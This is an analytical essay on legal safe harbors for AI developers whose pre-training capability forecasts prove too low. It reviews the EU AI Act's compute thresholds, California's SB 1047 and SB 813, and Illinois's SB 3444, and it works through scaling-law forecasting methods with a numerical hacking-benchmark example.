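# Safe harbors for AI developers who follow approved capability forecasting procedures

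## What a safe harbor for missed capability forecasts would do

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from a specified legal consequence if it met certain conditions. Some proposed rules would impose duties on developers of large AI models based on the capabilities they predict for a model before training it, and would penalize a developer whose prediction proved too low. A safe harbor would spare a developer that penalty if it had followed an approved forecasting procedure and kept the records to show it.

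A capability forecast is a developer's dated statement, made before or during training, of what the finished model will be able to do. The trigger is the level of capability at which legal duties begin to apply to a model. A forecast miss occurs when a finished model reaches the trigger after its developer forecast that it would not. Forecasting too high is also an error, but it does not count as a miss here because the developer has only taken on duties it did not owe. An approved procedure is a forecasting method that a regulator or certifier has accepted as qualifying for the safe harbor. A certifier is a body that vouches for forecasting procedures or for a developer's use of them.

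In a hypothetical example, a law imposes duties on the developer of any model that will score 75% or more on a benchmark of hacking tasks. Before a training run, a developer files a forecast that its model will score below 75%, and it trains the model without taking on the duties. If the finished model scores 75% or more, under a safe harbor the developer can avoid the penalty only by showing that it followed the approved forecasting procedure.

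### Why a rule would rest on a forecast

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a model's capabilities can generally be measured only after training, which makes it hard to regulate the model's development based on them. A regulator can still test the finished model before release, which is soon enough for some duties.

Protections against theft take time to build, and a thief can steal a model from the developer's servers before release, so waiting until release to start on them is too late. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), Belfield proposes that before a large training run begins, developers tell governments, and in some cases the public, what capability level they expect and whether the model will approach any risk threshold. Outside testers could then plan their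 work, and national cyber agencies could help protect the run from espionage or sabotage. Belfield adds that the burden should be small, because companies that signed the voluntary safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit should already have these predictions.

Lawmakers have so far mostly avoided the timing problem by regulating training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can calculate in advance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that compute was the most suitable metric then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capability and risk. But it is only a proxy for them. As training methods improve, developers can build a capable model with less compute, and a fixed threshold starts to miss dangerous models. *Legal Considerations* gives this as a reason for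 adding a capability test. A 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 included one, covering models that "could reasonably be expected" to perform at a stated level.

Lawmakers who want duties during training to depend on a model's capability rather than its compute must rely mostly on a forecast. The developer will usually have to make that forecast because it knows the design, the data and the results of its earlier models. But the developer also saves money if the forecast is low.

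### Liability for the result and liability for the method

Under liability for the result, a developer pays whenever it forecasts that a model will not reach the trigger and the finished model does, however carefully the developer made the forecast. This rule is easy to enforce because the regulator only has to compare the forecast with a test score, without understanding how the developer made the forecast. It also gives the developer a reason to leave a margin for error and to invest in better forecasting.

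Penalizing developers for missed forecasts punishes bad luck. Suppose a developer forecasts a score that its model will stay below with 95% probability. Even if that probability is right, the model will reach or exceed the bound one time in twenty. If twenty developers each make a faultless forecast of this kind, with the bound set exactly at the trigger, on average one of them will miss and be penalized. Belfield accepts that such surprises will happen despite the best efforts of companies, governments and experts.

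Penalising every miss also changes how developers forecast and test. A cautious company can protect itself by forecasting that every model will reach the trigger, but its forecasts then no longer help distinguish one model from another. A regulator may accept this if it thinks the duties impose little burden. A less scrupulous company has a reason to test its finished model less thoroughly, since testing might reveal a miss.

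Removing the penalty altogether creates the opposite problem. A low forecast would then postpone expensive duties and carry no penalty if it proved wrong, and a forecaster can easily skew the assumptions without lying outright. Belfield hopes openness will provide some discipline, because outsiders can compare what a company predicted with what it built. That may be enough for voluntary disclosure, but it looks weak where a low forecast saves the developer money.

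When developers are liable for their forecasting method, the penalty depends on how they made the forecast. Ordinary negligence law works roughly this way, with a court deciding afterwards whether the defendant took reasonable care. Developers would not know in advance what counts as reasonable care in capability forecasting, because there is no long-settled professional practice for a court to measure them against. Hindsight makes this problem worse, because almost any forecast looks careless once the model has scored well above it.

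A safe harbor sets the standard in advance. The developer is liable for the result by default but has a defence based on its method. In the invented example, the regulator would have to show only that the model reached 75%, not that the developer was careless. The developer would then have to show that it had followed the approved procedure. If it had skipped a step or could not produce the records, it would be liable as if there were no safe harbor.

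A safe harbor could let a developer train a dangerous model without the precautions the law meant to require and face no penalty. It is worthwhile only if the approved procedure makes missed forecasts rarer or smaller than the threat of a penalty alone would. A poor procedure would leave the public worse off than no safe harbor at all, because it would grant immunity for using a bad method and weaken the incentive to find a better one. The case for a safe harbor therefore depends heavily on how well anyone can forecast capabilities, which is an empirical question.

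### What EU law requires now

One duty in the EU's AI Act already depends on what a developer knows about an unfinished model, though in practice that knowledge is about compute. The Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the companies that place these models on the EU market, to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

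*Article 52* in the European Commission's text obliges a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed much of the Act's regime for high-risk AI systems (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026) but left the 10^25 figure and the two-week deadline unchanged.

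Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate its total training compute before a large run starts, which is possible because companies reserve computing capacity in advance. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks. If it does not, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, during training and afterwards, and notify the Commission if the total is going to reach the threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

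They describe two ways of making the estimate:

- From the hardware: C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U the average share of that peak that the run achieves.
- From the model's design: for many language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. The Commission's worked example has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

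Providers may use any other method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A reported total of 9 × 10^24 is therefore compatible with a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24, and part of that range is above the threshold. The guidelines slightly resemble a safe harbor because they allow for honest errors in the estimate. Providers must still notify once they learn that the total will cross the threshold.

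A developer can estimate a training run's compute from its plans, because it largely chooses how much to use, but the plans alone do not show what the model will be able to do. The developer in the invented example can tell that a run of 10^27 operations is far above the EU threshold, and that it must give notice if it means to sell the model in the EU, regardless of the model's capabilities. To predict whether the model will score 75% on the hacking benchmark, it also needs a tool such as a scaling law, a fitted equation that relates a model's error or score to the resources used in training.

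The Commission's counting rules widen the gap. Providers may leave out compute spent on research that produces only a more efficient training technique. When they train a new model on the outputs of a "parent" model, a method called distillation, they may also leave out the compute used to train the parent. Both kinds of compute can make the new model more capable without adding to the reported total.

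Capability forecasts enter the EU procedure at one point, when a provider whose model crosses the threshold argues in its notification that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The guidelines tell the provider to include the benchmark results it has or expects, and they mention forecasts "based on scaling analyses". The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or prove to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. A provider could therefore lose an exemption it won with a forecast that proved too low. The guidelines set no fine for the bad forecast itself and no margin of error like the 30% for compute.

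Such a forecast is also harder to make than the one in the invented example, because the Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that rises with the most advanced models. The provider therefore has to predict its competitors' progress as well as its own.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requesting forecasts routinely. Providers can voluntarily follow the code to comply with the Act, and the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) covers the systemic-risk class. Signatories define risk tiers and, for each risk that has them, estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint estimates with other providers. They must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and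 uncertainties. This is a capability forecast in a broad sense, but it predicts when some future model will exceed a risk tier. A safe harbor of the kind discussed here needs a prediction about a particular model, which a regulator can later compare with that model's test results.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A provider that fails to notify may face a fine, but nothing in Articles 51 and 52, the guidelines or the code's provision on risk tiers penalises a developer merely because a finished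 model proved more capable than forecast. Under these EU provisions, both the safe harbor and the penalty it would protect developers from are therefore only proposals.

The Act does leave room for such a penalty to develop. Read literally, Article 52 requires a provider to give notice when it knows that its model will have high-impact capabilities, regardless of compute. But under the guidelines, only the compute thresholds trigger this duty until the Commission adopts further legislation. Article 51 provides for the Commission to supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators as the technology changes. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the compute threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter have urged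 the Commission to explore thresholds based on capability.

Suppose the Commission made a benchmark score one of the requirements. Under the guidelines, a provider should already give notice before training ends if it "can reasonably foresee" that its model is reasonably likely to meet a requirement. If a provider gave no notice because it had forecast a score below the threshold, and the model then reached it, the provider would have to argue about what it could reasonably have foreseen. That argument would be about its forecasting method, and no approved procedure yet exists to settle it.

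## Deciding what the protection covers

Before setting conditions for a safe harbor, a drafter has to decide which legal consequence it protects the developer from and how completely.

After a missed forecast, the regulator can fine the developer, and the developer may have to start paying for the security, testing and reporting required for a capable model. If someone steals or misuses the model, the people harmed can sue. If the state forgives the fine, it mainly loses some money and some deterrence. Lifting the duties leaves a dangerous model without precautions, and lifting liability for harm leaves the victims to bear their own losses.

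The protection can also be stronger or weaker. Suppose that in the invented example the finished model scores 78% on the hacking benchmark, three points above the trigger, and the developer proves that it followed the approved procedure. The law could treat that proof in different ways:

- As a complete defense, or immunity. The case is over, even if the regulator can show that the forecast was careless in some way the procedure did not address.
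- As grounds for a rebuttable presumption. The court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the regulator produces evidence that it did not, for instance that a new training technique had made the developer's older models a poor guide.
- As one piece of evidence. The court weighs it with everything else and may still find against the developer.

American legislators have tried several of these combinations since 2024, though never for a capability forecast made under an approved procedure.

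### The exemption in SB 1047

The closest precedent is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. By 5 June 2024, its sponsors had removed the expected performance test from the definition of a covered model. The definition then covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. But the bill still used a forecast to decide which covered models could be exempt from its main duties.

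Before training a covered model, a developer had to take steps including protecting it against theft, building the means to shut it down and writing a safety protocol. It could skip these steps if it determined that the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". The developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. One hazardous capability was enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer had to send the basis for its determination to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and certify it under penalty of perjury.

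Earlier drafts asked developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* notes. The June text set a lower standard and added that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Some certifications would therefore be wrong even if every developer was careful.

Since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, the bill let developers claim an exemption for a model if its general capability would be no greater than that of a reference model. The reference could be a model outside the law's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or a covered model that already had an exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a forum post about an earlier draft, explains that once one developer had obtained an exemption at some level of capability, others could rely on it for weaker models. A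 frontier developer with no suitable reference model could take on the bill's duties, train and test its model, and then claim the exemption.

The earlier wording required the new model to perform worse than the reference on all relevant benchmarks of general performance. The June text replaced this with "equal or lesser general capability" and required the Division to publish guidance on thresholds and benchmarks by July 2026. Under either wording, a general comparison can miss a specific ability such as hacking. In the invented example, suppose an exempt model scores 60% on the hacking benchmark. A new model could match it on general tests but score 78% on hacking because its developer trained it heavily on code.

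The bill also allowed for a "good faith error" about an exemption. If the developer reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped, it was deemed compliant, though only with the rules on claiming an exemption. Its other duties still applied if it had relied on an "unreasonable" exemption, but an exemption based on a reported good-faith error did not count as unreasonable. Together these provisions seem to excuse the developer for having trained the model without the precautions.

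Under the protection, the developer avoided a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of its training compute for a first violation, or 30% for a later one. Because a covered model used more than $100 million of compute, the maximum for a first violation was above $10 million. The developer still had to take on the duties before it could run the model again, and the bill left its liability under other laws unchanged.

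This is close to the safe harbor discussed here, but the large difference is that developers had no approved forecasting procedure to follow. The California Legislature made the excuse depend on good faith and prompt reporting. Its requirements on method were looser, and developers only had to take account of government guidance and industry best practice.

The 30-day limit was also a problem because people often get more out of a model months after training, when they find better prompts or give it better tools. A developer that discovered its error in the third month had missed the deadline, however good its forecast had been. Switching a model off does not help if someone has already copied it, so the clause could not make up for weak security during training.

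### The "catch-22" and the end of the exemption

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 18 June 2024, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set out amendments that removed the exemption.

One objection to the bill was that developers had to assess a model before it existed. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and called this a "perpetual catch-22". The Chamber argued that developers had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had determined that it was safe, so the bill would stop them from training frontier models at all.

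The bill's exemption was optional. A developer without one could still train its model if it took on the bill's duties first, then test the finished model and claim the exemption if the results allowed. The bill did forbid a developer to start training if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that someone could use the model to cause a critical harm, and this required some judgement about an untrained model. But a developer with good security and tight control over access could presumably meet that condition without predicting that the model would be harmless.

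The Chamber had a better point about evidence. A developer planning a run of 10^27 operations can first train models with a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute, see how their scores rise and extend the trend. That may be enough for reasonable assurance, which doesn't require proof. But the smaller runs test different models, so they may not reveal an ability that appears only at a larger scale, or the effect of training methods that the developer adopts later. In the invented example, a developer whose trend points to a score of 40% can be fairly comfortable certifying that its model will stay below 75%, but if the trend points to 70%, a modest error could mean that the model exceeds the limit.

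Some defenders of the exemption thought most cases would be easy. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi argued that by 2026 anyone training a model on $100 million of compute would be behind someone who had already trained a bigger one, so an exemption would have been available anyway. This argument works only if the bigger model was itself exempt, because being weaker than a hazardous model proves very little about whether a model is safe.

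The committee's other reason, a policy one, was that the bill treated advanced models above a certain level of compute as inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". One could reply that compute is only a proxy for capability, and that an exemption spares developers of large but harmless models pointless work. The committee preferred to correct the proxy by letting the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold, starting in 2027. That would move whole classes of models in or out of the law without anyone having to forecast what a particular model could do. The committee also thought the duties were light, since developers already claimed to do much of what the bill required. If so, an exemption saves developers little work, which hardly justifies the risk of exempting a dangerous model.

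Neither of the committee's reasons is an argument against forgiving a fine. The committee objected to removing duties for a model that may be dangerous, but the error clause did not remove them once the developer knew of its mistake. The clause was dropped because it covered mistakes about the exemption, which no longer existed. The legislature later passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

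### SB 813, from immunity to evidence

California's next attempt, SB 813, initially offered developers much stronger protection, and from a different consequence. The bill, introduced in 2025 by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private bodies certify AI models against voluntary safety standards. Developers that earned certification would have been eligible for certain legal protections, according to McNerney's office.

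In the March 2025 version, that protection was close to immunity. A defendant sued for injury or property damage had a complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct, if the model or application that caused the harm was certified at the time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but deploys the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee added that companies using certified products would have a reason not to look for dangers, because dangers they did not know about could not be used to show intent.

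McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care that would protect only developers. "Admissible evidence" could overcome the presumption if the court found that the evidence contradicted it.

The presumption probably helped defendants less than it sounds. In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so a presumption of care that contrary evidence can rebut changes little for either side. It would do much more in a law that made developers liable by default when their capability forecasts were wrong, because it would shift the burden to the regulator to show that the forecast was careless.

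The bill stalled in the Senate in May 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) summarizes a later version as a bill about standards and auditors, with no mention of the presumption. Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted wording, under which the fact that an auditor has carried out an audit to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a suit over harm from an AI system.

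The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that courts could already consider whether a company had met good industry standards, and that a company should be free to argue that meeting them was enough. The enacted clause mostly confirms this. Under the law, failing to meet one of its voluntary standards also does not by itself make anyone liable.

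A drafter could not just copy the audit clause into a law on forecasts. If the law penalizes every missed forecast, however careful the developer was, proof that the developer followed a good procedure might affect the size of the fine but nothing else. To give more protection, the drafter has to state explicitly in the safe harbor that following the procedure exempts the developer from the penalty, or at least shifts the burden of proof.

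### Illinois and liability for catastrophe

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), filed in the Illinois Senate in February 2026, would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by AI conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until release and publish a report on the model when it was released. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and security, and the developer could redact it to protect trade secrets.

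The definition had odd results. A developer that met the conditions could face a negligence suit over a disaster that killed 90 people but not over a similar one that killed 100. The shield also would not cover a cyberattack that a human directed with the model's help, because the provision on crimes applied only to conduct with "no meaningful human intervention".

One clause relied on a capability forecast. The developer did not have to publish anything if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model's capabilities or risks and those of a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that reasonably forecast no such difference would therefore have kept the shield without having to meet its main conditions. The bill did not require the developer to write the forecast down, use any particular method or report a mistake. A court could have examined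 whether the forecast was reasonable, but only after a catastrophe and with whatever records the developer happened to have.

OpenAI supported the bill in April, and a spokesperson praised "approaches like this" for reducing serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Quartz, 2026). *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, so protecting developers from liability for anything short of recklessness set the bar very low. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, objected that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak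 requirement.

In May OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," in testimony published in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had taken its silence on the shield as an endorsement. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill, which made publishing a protocol and a report mainly a condition of the shield. A developer that did not want the protection had no separate duty to publish either document. The sponsor had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

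The bill never left committee. Its last recorded action was on 22 May 2026, when its final deadline expired and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The legislature instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 315 requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year.

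### The narrowest workable version

The narrowest safe harbor that would still be useful lifts only the fine for the missed forecast. In the invented example, the developer tests its finished model, reports that it scores 78%, shows that it followed the approved procedure, and pays no fine. Once it knows about the miss, it owes all the duties that apply above 75% and must stop running the model until it has met them. If thieves took the model during training and used it to attack a hospital, the hospital can sue as if the safe harbor did not exist.

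The protection from fines has to cover any penalty for not having performed the duties during training, or the regulator could punish the same mistake under another heading. Within that limited scope, the protection should be a complete defense except in cases of dishonesty, because a rebuttable presumption would bring back the hindsight and uncertainty of negligence law.

The law also needs a better timing rule than the one in SB 1047. It could set a deadline for testing the finished model and require the developer to report any forecasting miss within a short, fixed period after discovering it. The developer then could not delay testing to avoid discovering a miss, but it would still be protected if a better test revealed one months later.

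Keeping the duties in place matters because a careful forecast does not make the finished model less dangerous. Keeping them also preserves some of the incentive to forecast accurately that the fine would have provided, since a developer that must withdraw a new model for several months while it builds up its security loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors.

Developers who follow an approved forecasting procedure should remain liable for harm, because most of the ways they can cause harm have little to do with forecasting. Compliance may establish that a developer made a sensible prediction, but not that it guarded the model properly, tested it thoroughly before release or responded to early reports of misuse. Protection from lawsuits would excuse carelessness that the certifier had never examined. If a suit concerns the forecast itself, the developer can still offer its compliance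 as evidence.

The main argument for a broader shield is that developers need a reason to take part. Following a procedure costs money, and a developer that admits a miss gives evidence to anyone who later wants to sue. Relief from a fine of 10% of compute costs may not matter much to a company worried about billions of dollars in damages. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* similarly defended McNerney's original bill as a predictable framework that encouraged companies to cooperate without heavy-handed regulation. This argument is strongest for a voluntary scheme such as SB 813, where legal protection was the main attraction. Under a law that already requires forecasts and fines developers for missing them, relief from the fine is itself an incentive, and legislators can strengthen it by raising the fine. They could address the fear of self-incrimination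 with a narrower rule that bars plaintiffs from using a reported miss as proof of carelessness but leaves them free to prove carelessness in other ways.

There is also a case for narrower protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that once developers had a certificate and immunity, they would have little economic reason to look for risks beyond what certification required. Protection from fines would have the same effect on a smaller scale. A developer that completes the procedure and then notices something worrying that the procedure does not cover has less reason to revise its forecast if it cannot be fined for getting it wrong.

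A fixed discount on the fine would be more predictable than letting the regulator decide case by case how much to forgive, which would bring back the uncertainty that a safe harbor is meant to remove. If following the procedure cut the fine by 80%, for example, a developer would know in advance what share it would owe, and it would still pay something if its forecast was wrong. Legislators could start with a smaller discount while the procedure is unproven and increase it if the forecasts turn out to be accurate.

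## Specifying a forecast by scaling-law extrapolation

A developer can prove that it followed a procedure only if the procedure left it few choices. For capability forecasts the obvious starting point is a scaling law fitted to the results of several smaller models. Choices along the way can easily move the prediction by ten points, so the procedure has to fix at least seven things in writing before the developer sees any results:

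- The benchmark, including its version, its scoring rule and the number of attempts a model gets at each task.
- The elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do.
- The compute range of the smaller runs: how many there must be, and how close the largest must come to the planned run.
- The equation that relates the score to compute.
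- The fitting method, down to the software settings.
- The upper bound, which is the score the model will stay below with a stated probability such as 95%, and the way to calculate it.
- The rule for comparing the upper bound with the trigger.

The number of attempts allowed per task also affects the forecast. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the exponent that governs how fast models improve with compute rose from about 0.12 with one attempt to about 0.38 with 10,000. A forecast for one attempt per task therefore does not apply to a test that allows a hundred.

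### Forecasting the loss

Developers are best at forecasting a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The usual equation, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022 and researchers call the Chinchilla equation, is:

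L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss of the trained model.
- N is the number of parameters (P in the European Commission's compute formula).
- D is the number of tokens in training.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a describe the extra loss from having too few parameters. If a is 0.3, a model with ten times the parameters has half as much of it.
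- B and b do the same for having too little data.

The developer knows N and D for each smaller run and measures L. It then finds the best-fitting values of E, A, B, a and b, and puts the planned N and D into the equation.

Scaling-law extrapolation can predict a model's final loss very accurately. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, registered a forecast for a training run of 10^23 operations before starting it. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used about 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

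That result also depended on how the team extrapolated from the smaller runs. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 of the smaller runs from the same project to predict seven larger ones. A plain Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149 on average, in the natural-log units of loss. The Marin team's own forecast, based on much the same evidence, was off by 0.018, about an eighth as much.

In the standard method for fitting a scaling law, software starts from a grid of guesses for the five unknowns, improves each guess until the fit stops getting better, and keeps the best result. It measures fit by comparing the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, with less weight given to outliers. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and searched for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one this method returned. When those curves were extended to 300 times the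 compute of the largest run, the compute they predicted for a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

More careful fitting only partly helps. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of about 75. Because loss falls slowly with compute, a huge difference in compute may mean only a modest difference in loss, but that can still change a test score a lot. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that finds the range of predictions from all the near-best curves. A procedure could adopt it and require the developer to forecast from the most capable end of that range.

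Naming a popular method is also not enough, because the method may be biased. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) finds that a widely used method for splitting compute between parameters and data is biased even on artificial data with no noise. A certifier can catch this sort of bias with little compute by testing a proposed method on artificial data generated from a known curve.

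In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) point out that the equation's D does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, and that the equation always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, although a larger model can do worse when data is scarce. They fitted the equation to the lower-compute runs in five published collections of language models and used it to predict the loss of roughly the top tenth by compute. The typical error ranged from about 2% to 10% of the loss. They also stress that a fit holds for one architecture, one data distribution and one training recipe, so the smaller runs in an approved procedure would have to share all three with the planned run. A developer that plans to repeat data would need an equation with a term for repetition, such as the one Bryant and Liu propose.

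### From loss or compute to a test score

Since the trigger is a test score, the developer has to get from loss to score or leave loss out altogether.

The two-step route first predicts the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. The second step usually assumes an S-shaped curve:

S = g + h / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

Here S is the score, g is the score a very weak model gets by guessing, and g + h is the highest score the curve allows. M is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and g + h, and k is the steepness of the curve. An error in the predicted loss causes an error in the predicted score, which is largest where the curve is steep.

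The second step is unreliable even when the first is perfect. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, gave such curves the true loss and still found an average error of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks. The error was about four times as large on model families unlike those used to fit the curves as it was on new runs of familiar models. Their neural network cut the average error to 1.99 points, but it needs scores from the first fifth of the run it is predicting. A developer could therefore use it to revise a forecast (covered in the next section) but not to make the one it files before training.

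The direct route fits the score to compute and ignores loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose the equation

−ln S = F/C^r

where C is training compute and F and r are fitted numbers, different for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first adjust the score for guessing. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the equation to the runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the larger ones. The average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step route. Some benchmarks were harder. In a separate test of the direct equation, the error on GSM8K was 5.6 points.

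This is decent evidence for the direct route, but only over short distances, because the largest model had 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. To extrapolate by the same factor to a planned run of 10^27 operations, a developer would need to include a run of about 1.5 × 10^26 in the fit. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests predictions over a factor of about 18, still well short of the hundredfold gap in the example below.

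It seems reasonable to extrapolate test scores directly by default where the smaller models already score well above chance. Where they do not, there is no trend in the scores to extend, and the developer needs an intermediate measure. Below about 10^21 operations, Marin's models scored near chance, but the probability they gave to correct answers rose smoothly. Marin therefore forecast those probabilities and used outside models to convert them into scores.

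### The invented example, worked through

Suppose the developer in the invented example has trained three smaller models before its planned run of 10^27 operations. Suppose also that the approved procedure prescribes the direct route, using a straight line fitted to the log-odds of the score against the logarithm of compute. The odds are the score divided by 100% minus the score, so a score of 10% has odds of 10/90, or about 0.11, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Using log-odds keeps the predicted score between 0% and 100%.

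| Training compute | Score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 10^24 | 18% | 0.22 | −1.52 |
| 10^25 | 31% | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| 10^27 (forecast) | 64% | 1.81 | 0.59 |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the odds. The best-fitting line is

log-odds = −1.505 + 0.699 × (log10 C − 24)

and at 10^27 it gives 0.59, or a score of about 64%.

That is the central forecast, and the model is about as likely to score above it as below it. To get an upper bound, the developer needs the standard error, which is roughly the typical size of the forecast's error. Assume this is 0.3 in log-odds and that errors follow a normal distribution. The 95% upper bound is then 0.59 + 1.645 × 0.3 = 1.08, which is a score of 74.7%. The 99% bound is 0.59 + 2.326 × 0.3 = 1.29, or 78.4%. The developer can train without the duties if the rule uses the 95% bound, but not if it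 uses the 99% bound.

The developer's forecast statement might read as follows:

> The developer signed, dated and filed this forecast before training. The planned run will use 10^27 operations and the attached training recipe. The forecast is for the score on the current version of the hacking benchmark named in the law, with one attempt per task and the attached prompts and tools. Smaller runs of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations scored 10%, 18% and 31%. A straight line fitted by least squares to the log-odds of these scores against log10 compute gives a central forecast of 64%. With a standard error of 0.3 in log-odds, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 74.7%. This is below the 75% trigger, so the developer will train without the duties. The forecast lapses if the developer changes the recipe or exceeds the planned compute.

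The words "one-sided" matter because many statistical programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end and would put the upper end here at 76%. The last sentence matters because 5% more compute, or a standard error of 0.31 instead of 0.30, would push the 95% bound over the trigger.

Three runs are far too few in practice. A straight line has two unknowns, so three runs barely test it, and other equations fit the scores nearly as well. Krajewski and colleagues' equation comes within one percentage point of all three scores and predicts 55% at 10^27. A straight line through the raw percentages comes within two percentage points and predicts 51%. The choice of equation therefore moves the central forecast by up to 13 percentage points, much more than the gap between the 95% and 99% bounds. A developer that could choose its equation after seeing the scores would have an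 incentive to pick the one with the most favorable forecast.

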